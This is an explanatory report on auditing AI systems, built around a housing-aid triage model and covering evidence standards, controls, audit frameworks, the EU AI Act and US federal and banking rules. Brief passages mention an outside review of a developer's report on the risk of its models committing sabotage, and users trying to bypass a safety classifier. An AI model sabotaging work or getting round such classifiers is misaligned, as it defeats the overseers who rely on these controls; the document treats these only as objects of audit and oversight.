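# Audit questions for AI systems and the records that answer them

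## What an audit is and what counts as evidence

An AI audit is a systematic check of whether an AI system and the organisation that runs it meet a stated set of requirements. Five questions cover most of an audit: what the system is for (its intended use), whether anyone has shown that it does that job (validation), what result it had to reach before release (the readiness threshold), how the organisation watches it in use (monitoring), and who can stop it (halt authority). An auditor cannot answer any of these from a policy document alone, because a policy records what the organisation meant to do rather than what it did.

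The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which is not specific to AI, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far an organisation meets the audit criteria. Definitions specific to AI differ over independence. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, cites a recent book that defines an AI audit as a rigorous evaluation of a system's claims, expectations or standards, and notes that other scholars consider the auditor's independence central. Diakopoulos suggests that "evaluation" may be the better word when a product team checks its own work.

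Suppose a city housing office uses a model to mark urgent applications for housing aid so that staff handle them the same day. A *criterion* is the rule, standard or promise against which the auditor compares what they find, such as the office's promise to handle every urgent application on the day it arrives. A *control* is a measure that should prevent, detect or limit a risk, such as a test, an approval or an alarm. A *record*, which some auditors call an artifact, is any document, log, dataset or file that the organisation holds about its system. *Evidence* is a record, interview or test result that the auditor has checked and that bears on an audit question. An *audit question* concerns a named risk, and the auditor must be able to answer it with a stated criterion and obtainable records. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, published a set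 of such questions with matching procedures in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

### The model, the system and the test

The *model* in the housing office is the trained program that reads an application and returns an urgency score. The *system* is everything that turns the score into help: the application form, the cut-off above which a score counts as urgent, the work queue, the caseworkers who can overrule the model, and the logs. The system can fail even when the model works well. If the model correctly scores an urgent application at four in the afternoon but the queue refreshes only at midnight, the applicant waits until the next day and the office breaks its promise, even though the model passes every test.

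*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts audits by this distinction and adds a third level, governance, which covers who decides and who oversees. The paper is about developers of the most capable models, but the trade-off it describes applies more generally. An audit of the model gives the most direct view of what it can do, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest. An audit of governance is cheap and its findings last, but it can miss what the technology is doing.

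Developers build a model from *training data*, the past examples from which it learns. They should then measure it on *test data*, examples held back from training, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen and badly on new ones. For the housing-aid model the most important measure is *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that the model finds:

sensitivity = urgent applications the model marked ÷ all urgent applications

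If caseworkers judged 100 applications in the test data urgent and the model marked 92 of those, its sensitivity is 92%. This figure depends on the caseworkers' judgments being correct. It also doesn't measure false alarms. A model that marked every application as urgent would have a sensitivity of 100% and be useless, so an auditor always needs to know how many non-urgent applications the model marked as well.

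### From record to evidence

Suppose the office tells the auditor in a one-page report that the model found 92% of urgent applications in a test on 1,000 past cases. At this point the report is a record. The auditor uses four checks to decide whether it is also evidence, and for what.

The auditor first checks where the page came from. It is a summary by the supplier's sales staff, so the auditor asks the engineer who ran the test for the original results file. The auditor then checks the date and learns that the engineer ran the test in February, but the office switched to a retrained version in April. The auditor asks the engineer to repeat the test on the April version and watches. The model again finds 92 of the 100 urgent applications. Checking that the data is complete takes longer. The office's register lists 1,150 applications for the test period, but the test left out 150 that came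 in on paper because the data export skipped them. Caseworkers had judged 20 of those urgent, and when the engineer runs the model on the scanned forms, it marks only 10 of the 20. Its sensitivity over the whole period is therefore 102 out of 120, or 85%.

Finally, the evidence must be relevant to the question. The office approved the model for all applications, including paper ones, so the corrected file is directly relevant to whether the model does its intended task. To check whether staff act on a mark the same day, the auditor needs the queue's log instead.

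Financial auditors must meet much the same requirements. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires an auditor who relies on information from the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them, and to judge whether it is detailed enough for the purpose. A single overall percentage would not have been detailed enough here, because it hid the difference between online and paper forms. The board does not expect auditors to be experts in forged documents, but an auditor who sees signs that someone has altered a document must change the planned work.

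### Controls on paper and in operation

A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors need different records to check each. *Design effectiveness* is whether the control would work if staff carried it out as written. *Operating effectiveness* is whether staff did carry it out as written, and whether it worked, over the period under audit. The terms come from financial auditing. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's controls over its financial reporting, requires the auditor to test both and to check whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do so.

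An auditor can examine the design of the housing office's monitoring from the monitoring plan alone. Suppose the plan requires staff to review 50 marked applications a week and raise an alert if too many look non-urgent. Even if staff follow it faithfully, they will catch false alarms but never the worst error, an urgent application that the model failed to mark, because nobody looks at the unmarked ones.

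Now suppose the office repairs the plan so that staff sample unmarked applications too. The auditor can tell whether the repaired control operates only from a history, such as twelve months of alerts and responses. The auditor expects 52 weekly reviews and finds 49, with nine alerts, eight of which staff answered within the two days the plan allows. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, so this is not automatically a failure, but the auditor has to find out what happened in the three missing weeks and to the ninth alert. A log with no alerts would be harder to interpret, because nothing may have gone wrong or the alarm may have been broken. The simplest way to find out is to feed in a case that should set it off.

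Auditors give more weight to tests that cover a longer period, and they need less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than that it does. How a control operates can differ greatly from how it was designed. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on file but left known security flaws unpatched.

### How much evidence is enough

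Auditing standards require evidence that is *sufficient* in quantity and *appropriate* in quality. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors call the Yellow Book, sets the rules for audits of US government programmes. Under its evidence chapter, *Requirements: Evidence*, evidence is sufficient if it would persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. GAO divides quality into relevance, validity (whether the evidence represents what it purports to) and reliability (whether it holds up when someone measures again or looks for support elsewhere). Greater risk requires more and better evidence. Volume does not make up for poor quality, so ten thousand test results from the wrong version of a model are weaker evidence than a few hundred from the right one.

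How sure the auditor must be depends on the kind of conclusion they have agreed to give. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) distinguishes two levels in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for assurance work outside financial statements. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states outright that the office's published sensitivity figure is correct in all important respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest the figure is wrong.

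The two sentences can look alike to a hurried reader, and neither level of assurance is a guarantee, but the work behind them differs a good deal. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must examine the design of the relevant controls and establish, by more than asking staff, that the organisation has put them in place. If the auditor's conclusion relies on those controls, the auditor must also test how they operate. For limited assurance, it can be enough to consider how the organisation produced its figure, look into the areas where an error is likely, and investigate further only if something seems wrong.

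### Five kinds of record

Most of what an organisation can hand over falls into one of five kinds.

| Kind of record | Housing-aid example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy or plan | Monitoring plan | What the organisation undertook to do, and whether the design could work | That anyone did it |
| Specification | Statement of the model's task, users and exclusions | What the builders and buyers intended | That the finished system matches it, or that staff keep to it |
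| Test result | Results file for the 1,150 past applications | How one version did on one set of data | How a later version does, or how the model treats applicants unlike those in the test |
| Operating log | Alerts and responses, with times | What happened in use, when and how often | Anything the system does not log, or whether a response was wise |
| Decision record | Signed approval for release | Who decided, when, and on what information | That the information was true, or that staff carried out the decision |

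An auditor learns most from records by comparing two that should agree. Gomez and colleagues list such checks for AI developers. An auditor can compare the digital fingerprint of the model that passed its safety tests with that of the model in use to see whether they are the same file. The auditor can also compare the minutes of the board's risk committee with the release dates to find any release that went ahead despite an unresolved objection.

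Such comparisons are easier if someone has kept the records together from the start. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) present medical devices as a model. Manufacturers had to keep a "design history file" covering a device's requirements, its reviews and tests, each design change, and a risk analysis that they updated as new risks emerged.

Some controls leave no written record, and even good records need someone to explain them, so auditors also interview staff, watch them work and repeat tests themselves. The PCAOB ranks audit methods by how much evidence each ordinarily yields. From least to most, they are asking, watching, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. Interviews alone are never enough to conclude that a control works, but they are often the quickest way to learn where to look. For example, a caseworker might mention, out of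 the manager's hearing, that nobody opens the alert e-mails. GAO rates interviews as more reliable when people can speak freely and have direct knowledge of the matter.

Watching people work covers only the time of the visit, and they may behave differently with an auditor in the room. One way around these limits is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a single application from the form to the caseworker's decision, using the same screens as the staff and asking questions at each step.

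Re-running a test gives strong evidence because the auditor does not have to rely on someone else's account of the result. Running the model again on the original applications checks the reported count of 92 out of 100, while recalculating the percentage checks only the arithmetic. The auditor needs the exact model version, test data and settings, and several runs if the model can give different answers to the same input. When there are too many cases to check, the auditor can use a random sample, such as a sample of alerts, to estimate the failure rate for the whole year. Checking suspicious-looking alerts is a good way to find faults, but the auditor cannot project their failure rate onto the rest.

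### Who asks, who pays and who sees the answer

The same test file can pass through the hands of very different auditors.

| Type | Who asks | Who usually pays | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board or senior management | The organisation | Management and the board |
| External audit | The organisation, a customer or an outside researcher | Whoever asks | Whoever asked, and the public if they publish |
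| Certification | The organisation that wants the certificate | The same organisation | The certifier and the organisation see the findings; outsiders see the certificate |
| Regulatory inspection | A public authority with legal powers | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The authority and the organisation, and the public where the law or the authority allows |

ISO uses a slightly different scheme. It calls an internal audit "first party", an audit by a customer or another interested outsider "second party", and a certification or regulatory audit "third party". If the housing office sends its own auditor to the supplier of its model, that is a second-party audit.

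Auditors with more independence tend to have less access. Internal auditors can inspect training data and development records, while outsiders often see only what the model returns when they query it, according to Raji and colleagues. But the organisation under audit pays its internal auditors, so outsiders may suspect that it is in effect assessing itself. Hiring an outside firm does not fully remove this problem, particularly if the firm also hopes to sell the organisation consulting. Hiring one also does not guarantee access. Gomez and colleagues report that when the AI developer Anthropic had the evaluation group METR review its report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. On the PCAOB's ranking, such responses are closer to an interview than to a re-run.

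A regulator can compel access, but the public may never learn what it found. The PCAOB, which writes standards for audit firms and inspects them, is an exception because the law requires it to publish a report on each inspection. It inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. No other US regulator with inspection powers has to publish such reports, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The article also sees reason to suspect that the board is under pressure to overlook failings at the largest firms.

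## How a risk becomes a question and a request for records

An auditor with full access to an organisation's files still has to decide what to look for in them. The auditor usually starts with a harm the AI system could cause, works out how it would happen, and asks about whatever is supposed to prevent it. The auditor can then use the reason for each question to decide which records to request.

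### The housing-aid model

The housing office in the running example bought its model from an outside supplier, which also maintains and retrains it. The office receives 50,000 applications a year. About 4% of them, or 2,000, are urgent, for example because a family will lose its home within days. The share varies with the season. The supplier took its test cases from a very cold week in January, when more than 10% were urgent. Applications that the model does not mark as urgent wait in an ordinary queue for about three weeks.

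The main harm is an urgent application left in that ordinary queue. If the 85% sensitivity that the auditor calculated for the test period held all year, the model would miss 300 of the 2,000 urgent cases. A false alarm does much less harm, since it takes a few minutes of a caseworker's time on an application that could have waited. But enough false alarms would keep caseworkers from clearing the urgent queue in a day, so they can also delay urgent applications.

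### From a harm to a failing answer

The auditor first states who could be harmed and what they could lose. "The model may be inaccurate" is too vague, because some inaccuracies harm nobody.

The next step is to describe how the harm could happen. Suppose the office redesigns its online form in September and moves the eviction date into a new field that the model does not read. The model then gives many urgent applications a low score, and nobody notices because they look like all the others in the ordinary queue.

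The auditor then looks for a control on that path. In this example, the control is the weekly sample of unmarked applications. If the path had no control, the auditor could report that straight away.

The fourth step is to write a question about the specific risk, such as "Over the past year, did caseworkers read a random sample of unmarked applications every week, and did someone act within two days when they found too many urgent ones?" "Is the system monitored?" is too broad, because the office could truthfully answer yes if its IT department gets a message whenever the server goes down.

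The weekly sample and the two-day limit come from the office's own monitoring plan, which serves as the criterion. Criteria can also come from laws, regulators' guidance, and established standards in related fields such as cybersecurity, according to experts whom GAO brought together for its 2021 framework. One of them warned that an organisation's general principles alone are not enough to judge whether a system meets its objectives. An organisation's rules can also be too lax. If the plan called for action only after 100 missed cases, the office could follow it while families lost their homes, so the auditor also has to compare the criterion with the harm.

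The auditor asks for the records the control would have produced if it had worked: the weekly sample lists, the caseworkers' judgment on each application, the alert log, and the change logs for the form and the model. Asking early helps because records may be deleted. Gomez and colleagues give a hypothetical audit finding in which an AI developer's routine deletion rules had removed key data before anyone could investigate an incident.

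To test this path, the auditor finds the September change in the form's log, checks whether the samples from the following weeks contain more missed cases, and has a second caseworker judge some of the sampled applications without seeing the first judgment.

Before opening any of these files, the auditor writes down which answers would count as failure, because it is easy to excuse a gap after seeing it. One missed week in a quiet month might be tolerable, but a missed week right after a change to the form would not be, and neither would an unanswered alert. If no answer could count as failure, the question needs rewriting.

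Broad questions are still useful at the start of an audit. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, the chief data scientist of the innovation lab at Norway's national audit office, recommends asking whether there is a clear goal for what the system should achieve. Beckstrom points out that an auditor can ask this without specialist knowledge of AI.

### Questions, risks and records in the published frameworks

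Auditors rarely start from scratch, because several public bodies have published lists they can work from. The lists differ in which steps they supply between identifying a risk, writing a question about it and requesting records.

GAO's framework divides four principles (governance, data, performance and monitoring) into 31 practices. For each practice, a table lists "Questions to Consider" beside "Audit Procedures", which cover what to collect, what to review and whom to interview. One question in the row on planning is "What is the established frequency for monitoring the AI system?" Beside it, GAO tells the auditor to collect the monitoring plans and schedules, review whether the frequency is feasible and suits the particular use, and interview the developers, engineers and managers involved, but nothing in that row requires the auditor to re-run a test.

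To choose the practices, GAO held 34 interviews, reviewed 68 publications and convened a two-day forum in September 2020 with 23 experts from 20 organisations. It kept a practice if at least two independent sources described it as important, and then sent the draft to the forum's participants for comment. This process is good evidence that informed people agreed on the practices, but GAO did not set out to measure whether audits built on them catch more faults. GAO says that the framework does not set exact criteria or an acceptable level of performance, and that not every practice applies to every system. Many of the framework's questions begin "To what extent", so the auditor has to decide how much is enough.

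The framework in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) pairs nearly every question with a risk. For example, outside experts may build an algorithm and then leave, taking their knowledge with them, so the auditor asks whether the organisation has documented its arrangements with suppliers. The questions fall under four perspectives: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights and back-ups. Ethics is a fifth perspective without its own questions; the court links ethical principles to questions under the other four.

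The auditor first answers seven general questions, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data, whether it learns, and whether it advises a person or acts alone. The answers determine which of the other questions apply. The court also published the framework as a spreadsheet that auditors can filter by category and principle, according to Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*.

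Some of the pairs are weak. Six of the fifteen privacy questions list the same risk, that the organisation does not comply with data protection law, and the entry doesn't identify who would be hurt or how. The framework also doesn't list the records needed to answer each question, so an auditor could usefully read it alongside GAO's.

The court applied the framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and found that only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses the quality of passport photographs and could not independently verify that it did so correctly. The court warned that this could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

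The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists only records. It contains more than ninety items that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, requests before visiting an organisation. Several would be useful in the housing office: accuracy test plans and results, change logs, tests of how well people review the system's output, documented trade-off decisions, and the accuracy and bias results a supplier provided during procurement. Others, such as firewall rules and certificates for destroyed data, have little to do with a family stuck in the wrong queue.

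A list like this helps an organisation prepare and lets an auditor quickly spot what is missing. But it does not link the documents to risks or questions, so it does not help the auditor decide which of the ninety to read closely. The housing office could hand over all of them without anyone noticing that the model does not read the new eviction field.

The most complete attempt to connect risks, expectations and records is an audit catalogue with a "helper tool". The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published the first version in 2020, and Brazil's has since joined them. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, says that the first version drew on audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of machine learning and scientific findings. According to the UK's National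 Audit Office (NAO), the current catalogue covers governance and accountability, data quality and management, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control, and live operation. At each stage it turns AI-specific risks into a checklist of what a public body should have done. The helper tool sets out the controls auditors should expect and makes evidence easier to collect.

In an article on the first version of the catalogue, the NAO warned that developers often concentrate on improving one numerical score and neglect fairness or legal compliance. The people who own a model rarely built it, and they may never have explained what they needed. Public bodies that rely on outside companies may take on a model without knowing how to maintain it. To check for such failures, Beckstrom looks for well-commented code, records of the hardware and software used, and an explanation of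 how the organisation will maintain the model in use.

Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, combined questions from the catalogue and the Dutch framework for one of its own audits. Its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* includes questions for systems bought from a supplier, such as which performance figures the buyer obtained and whether it received enough information about the supplier's data to judge whether the model suits its own cases. The auditors scored each answer 0 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high) and converted the scores into a percentage for each ethical principle.

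Such a percentage can hide a low rating on the most important requirement. A system that rates high on nine requirements and low on the tenth scores 90%, even if the tenth is the only control that protects applicants from the harm. Riksrevisjonen acknowledges that the requirements are not equally relevant to every system, so it calls the result an "activity level".

### Risk chains and auditable units

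A harm can often happen in several ways, with several controls on each, and an auditor has to choose among them. Gomez and colleagues describe how an internal auditor at a company building the most capable AI models could do this. The auditor begins with a risk register, a list of risks the company has rated by likelihood and impact. In their example register, one of the highest-rated risks is that outsiders use a model's hacking abilities to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack.

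The auditor maps the ways this could happen and breaks each one into a *risk chain*, the sequence of steps that ends in the harm, together with the controls that should interrupt it. Each control is then a candidate *auditable unit*, meaning a function, process or system that a single audit can cover.

The cyberattack example gives five units. Tests before release should reveal how good the model is at hacking, and the people who approve the release should give the results enough weight. Once the model is in use, a safety classifier (a program that screens its outputs) should block help with attacks. Monitoring should detect misuse that gets through, and an incident team should contain it. For each unit, the paper states what a successful audit would establish, for example that the classifier works reliably even when users try to bypass it. These statements are easy to turn into questions.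 A sample plan allots 100 days of audit work each to the pre-release tests and the classifier, and 80 to incident response.

One unit can protect against several risks. For example, an incident team may have to respond to both misuse and the theft of a model, so auditing that team covers more risks than auditing a control with a single purpose.

In the housing office's short chain, the applicant fills in the form, the model scores it, the cut-off determines whether the score counts as urgent, the queue passes the application on, and a caseworker acts. The weekly sample of unmarked applications can reveal a failure in any of the first three links, but not a queue that refreshes too late, because the applications it delays are marked.

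### One question from each family

The same derivation gives the auditor a first question for each of the five families.

| Family | Path to the harm | Audit question | Records to request first | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The office uses the model on applications it does not suit | Does the office use the marks only for the applications and decisions it approved? | Approved statement of use, staff instructions, queue log | Staff rely on the marks for an excluded group or task |
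| Validation | The model misses kinds of urgent case that nobody tested | Did anyone test the current version on every kind of application the office receives? | Results file, version record, register of applications | The test covered an older version or left out a group |
| Readiness threshold | The office releases a model that misses too many urgent cases | Did the office set a limit on missed cases before seeing the results, and did the model meet it? | Dated requirement, test report, signed approval | The office set no limit, set it afterwards, or ignored it without a waiver |
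| Monitoring | A new form makes the model miss more cases, and nobody notices | Did staff sample unmarked applications every week and act on what they found? | Sample lists, alert log, change logs | No sample followed a change, or nobody answered an alert |
| Halt authority | Staff know that the model is failing but cannot stop it | Can someone on duty suspend the model the same day, and can staff then sort applications by hand? | Written assignment of authority, access rights, report of the last drill | Nobody on duty has the power and the means, or the fallback cannot cope |

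The question about halting has two parts because stopping the model also carries a risk. With 50,000 applications a year and about 250 working days, staff would have to sort about 200 a day by hand. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported that when a benefits agency withdrew an algorithm for assessing applications, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Because the office bought its model, the supplier holds some of these records, including the original results file and the version history. GAO advises buyers to write access to data, models and parameters into their contracts. The auditor's first request should therefore include the contract. The auditor should check whether it gives the office the right to see test results before planning an audit that depends on them.

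### How many questions, and how deep to test

A system whose mistakes do little harm needs a less thorough audit. Suppose the housing office also uses a program to sort general enquiries by language. A mistake delays a reply by a day, so the auditor might ask three questions and read a few documents. For the housing-aid model, where a mistake can leave a family homeless, the auditor would ask several questions about each link in the chain and repeat the important tests.

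The Netherlands Court of Audit judges an algorithm's degree of risk by its sophistication and its impact on citizens. Impact is the better guide to how much to ask. A one-line rule that sends urgent applications to the wrong queue does as much harm as a neural network that does the same, although the auditor will find the fault in the rule much faster. Gomez and colleagues add that effort should go where the most risk remains after existing controls. A severe risk with well-tested controls may therefore need less attention this year than a moderate one with none.

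The stakes also affect how many cases the auditor should check. At 85% sensitivity, and ignoring false alarms, the model would leave about 48,300 applications a year unmarked, and 300 of them, or one in 161, would be urgent. An auditor who reads 50 unmarked applications at random has a 73% chance of finding no urgent ones, and might then conclude that the model misses nothing. Reading 500 cuts that chance to about 4%. The extra work is reasonable here, though it would be hard to justify for the language sorter.

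Auditors can also leave questions out if they explain why. Riksrevisjonen did not assess "security by design" separately in the four systems it audited. It explained that the organisations' general security management already covered the ordinary risks and that none of the systems faced new, AI-specific attacks such as deliberately corrupted training data. A later auditor can check whether these reasons still hold.

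### Risks that are not on the list

The main objection to fixed lists is that they contain only the risks their writers knew about. GAO's two-source rule narrows its list further, since it excludes a danger that only one person has noticed. GAO's literature search ended in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. A list can also depend on assumptions about the technology. The European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) covers machine-learning systems whose life cycle has three stages that process data independently of each other. A model that keeps learning from live applications would not fit that division.

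Lists are still useful because they let auditors compare organisations and give those organisations what the NAO calls "fair warning" of what auditors will look for. They also include questions an auditor might otherwise miss. Someone who starts from a family in the wrong queue may never ask which employees can alter the model. The Dutch framework has a group of questions about access, and auditors using them in 2022 found a weakness in most of the organisations they audited.

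It therefore makes sense to derive the questions from harms first and then check a published list for anything missed. The risks also need regular review. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors who do not revisit their plan may keep checking areas that no longer matter while new risks go unexamined. They recommend that AI developers make an annual plan and update it during the year, for example every quarter. Updating a plan takes far fewer resources than carrying out more audits, because it mostly requires the time of the head of internal audit.

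An auditor can also look for unknown paths by working backwards. In the housing office, the auditor could take twenty applicants who lost their homes while they waited and trace each application back through the caseworker, the queue and the score to the original form. Any path the auditor had not already considered will need a new question.

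## Which records laws and standards require

When an organisation cannot produce a record an auditor asks for, the auditor first needs to know whether anyone required it. If a law did, the missing record is a breach. If the organisation was only following voluntary guidance, the auditor can still report a weakness but has to explain why it matters.

The records required for the housing-aid model depend on where the office is. In the European Union, the AI Act may apply. The two federal documents described below would not bind an office in a US city, because one covers federal agencies and the other covers banks. The auditor would have to rely on local law, the contract with the supplier and any voluntary standard the office had adopted.

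### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the most records for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to essential public benefits. They also include some AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and fewer fall on the *deployer*, which uses it. In the running example, the supplier is the provider and the housing office is the deployer.

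The housing-aid model is not obviously high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. This model affects only whose application staff handle first, so the supplier could argue that the entry does not apply. But a three-week wait can amount to a refusal for a family that will lose its home within days. The auditor should first ask for the supplier's written reasoning on the classification, because most of the other duties depend on it.

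Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare *technical documentation* before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- the intended purpose and the version
- the design and its main assumptions
- the origin of the training data, and how the provider labelled and cleaned it
- the test methods and results
- the measures for human oversight
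- the risk management system, later changes and the plan for monitoring after release

The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. In the housing office, a dated report with a version number would have shown, without an interview, that the test covered a version no longer in use.

Under Article 18, the provider keeps this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The minimum for automatically generated logs is only six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the office changes its form in September and the auditor arrives the following June, the design file will still exist, but the office may have lawfully deleted the logs from the weeks after the change. An office that wants a useful yearly audit should keep its logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

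National authorities can demand the technical documentation and, where they need it, the training and test data. The public usually sees only an entry in an EU database. An auditor hired by the housing office has no right under the Act to read the supplier's file, so access depends on the contract.

For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own documentation and quality management system before release, without outside review, and signs a declaration that the system complies. The main exception is biometric identification and similar uses, where the provider must bring in a *notified body*, an independent assessor approved by a national authority, unless it has applied official standards that cover the requirements. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which often involves a notified body too. A declaration of compliance from the supplier of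 the housing-aid model would therefore be a self-assessment.

### Later dates and missing standards

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists technical documentation, automatic logging, quality management and conformity assessment among the postponed duties. Until then, an auditor can use Annex IV as a list of documents to request, but cannot report a missing one as a breach of the Act. Separate transitional rules cover systems already on the market, so the auditor needs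 to know when the supplier first sold the model and whether its design has changed since.

The amendment also simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and for companies that have just outgrown that category, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A small supplier may therefore have a much shorter file than a large one. The amendment also lets more organisations, including deployers of high-risk systems, process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An office that has no test results by ethnic group because it believed it could not lawfully use the data may need to check whether it now can.

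The lawmakers cited late standards as one reason for the delay. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

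The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The others were still in development that month. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by CEN-CENELEC, the bodies that wrote the standard, describes it as covering the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI. A supplier can use the standard to organise its testing, but the standard does not set the sensitivity that a housing-aid model needs.

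These bodies' standards will fill in much of what the Act leaves open, so it matters how they reach their decisions. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Whether one file can cover two systems

A supplier may sell the same model to several cities and offer them all the same test report. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) argues that the Act gives auditors no test for deciding whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. The Act does address changes over time, because a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment.

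In one of Ferrario's examples, a provider has sold a hospital triage system to twelve healthcare institutions. During a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month at one hospital, whose engineers also modify it. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

Ferrario proposes treating two systems as the same only if they have the same function, face the same requirements for working properly, and meet those requirements to the same degree. Suppose another city validated the housing-aid model but accepts only online applications. The model's function is the same, but the housing office also needs it to read paper forms, so the office cannot use the other city's report to determine whether the model works for its own applications.

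Ferrario offers this as a way of thinking about the problem rather than a tested procedure. It is also stricter than an auditor usually needs. The other city's results are relevant evidence about online applications even if the two systems are not identical.

### US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, sets rules for their use of AI. Its current rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, apply across the executive branch, including independent regulators, but not to AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices described below.

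Those practices apply to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to housing. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes that certain uses, including access to public housing, are high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. If a federal agency ran the housing-aid model and decided it was not high-impact, an official would have to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency would normally have to publish a summary.

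Seven minimum practices require agencies to test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer affected people a review or appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency that cannot see a supplier's code or data must still test the system. It can query the system and study the outputs, or give the supplier test cases and obtain the results.

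The impact assessment is probably the most useful record for an auditor because OMB specifies its contents. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. It also includes comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. That person must receive the reviewer's comments when making the decision. An auditor can check this by comparing the dates of the comments and the signature.

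Other practices are harder to audit. Agencies must carry out testing and human review of systems in use "where feasible", include a fail-safe "when practicable" and offer appeals "when appropriate". If an agency skipped one of these, the auditor has to ask who decided that it was not feasible, practicable or appropriate, when, and why.

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. An agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. There are two main ways around this, and both leave records:

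- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a specific system if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must give written reasons based on a risk assessment, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.
- **Pilots.** A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks it centrally. OMB sets no maximum length, so an auditor should look for pilots that have quietly become permanent.

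Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, as far as the law allows, or state that they have none. Most must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. An outsider can compare the two, but OMB does not require agencies to publish the impact assessments or test results behind them. GAO and the agencies' inspectors general have the legal power to obtain these records. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a rejected applicant could not sue an agency just for ignoring it.

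### US banks

US bank regulators have moved away from firm requirements. From 2011, the guidance SR 11-7 set out how banks should test, document and govern their models. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say banks will face no supervisory criticism for not complying.

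An examiner cannot criticise a bank merely because it lacks the model inventory that SR 26-2 describes. Regulators can act, however, if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. For example, an examiner could object if a bank had lost track of which models it was using and was taking unsafe risks as a result.

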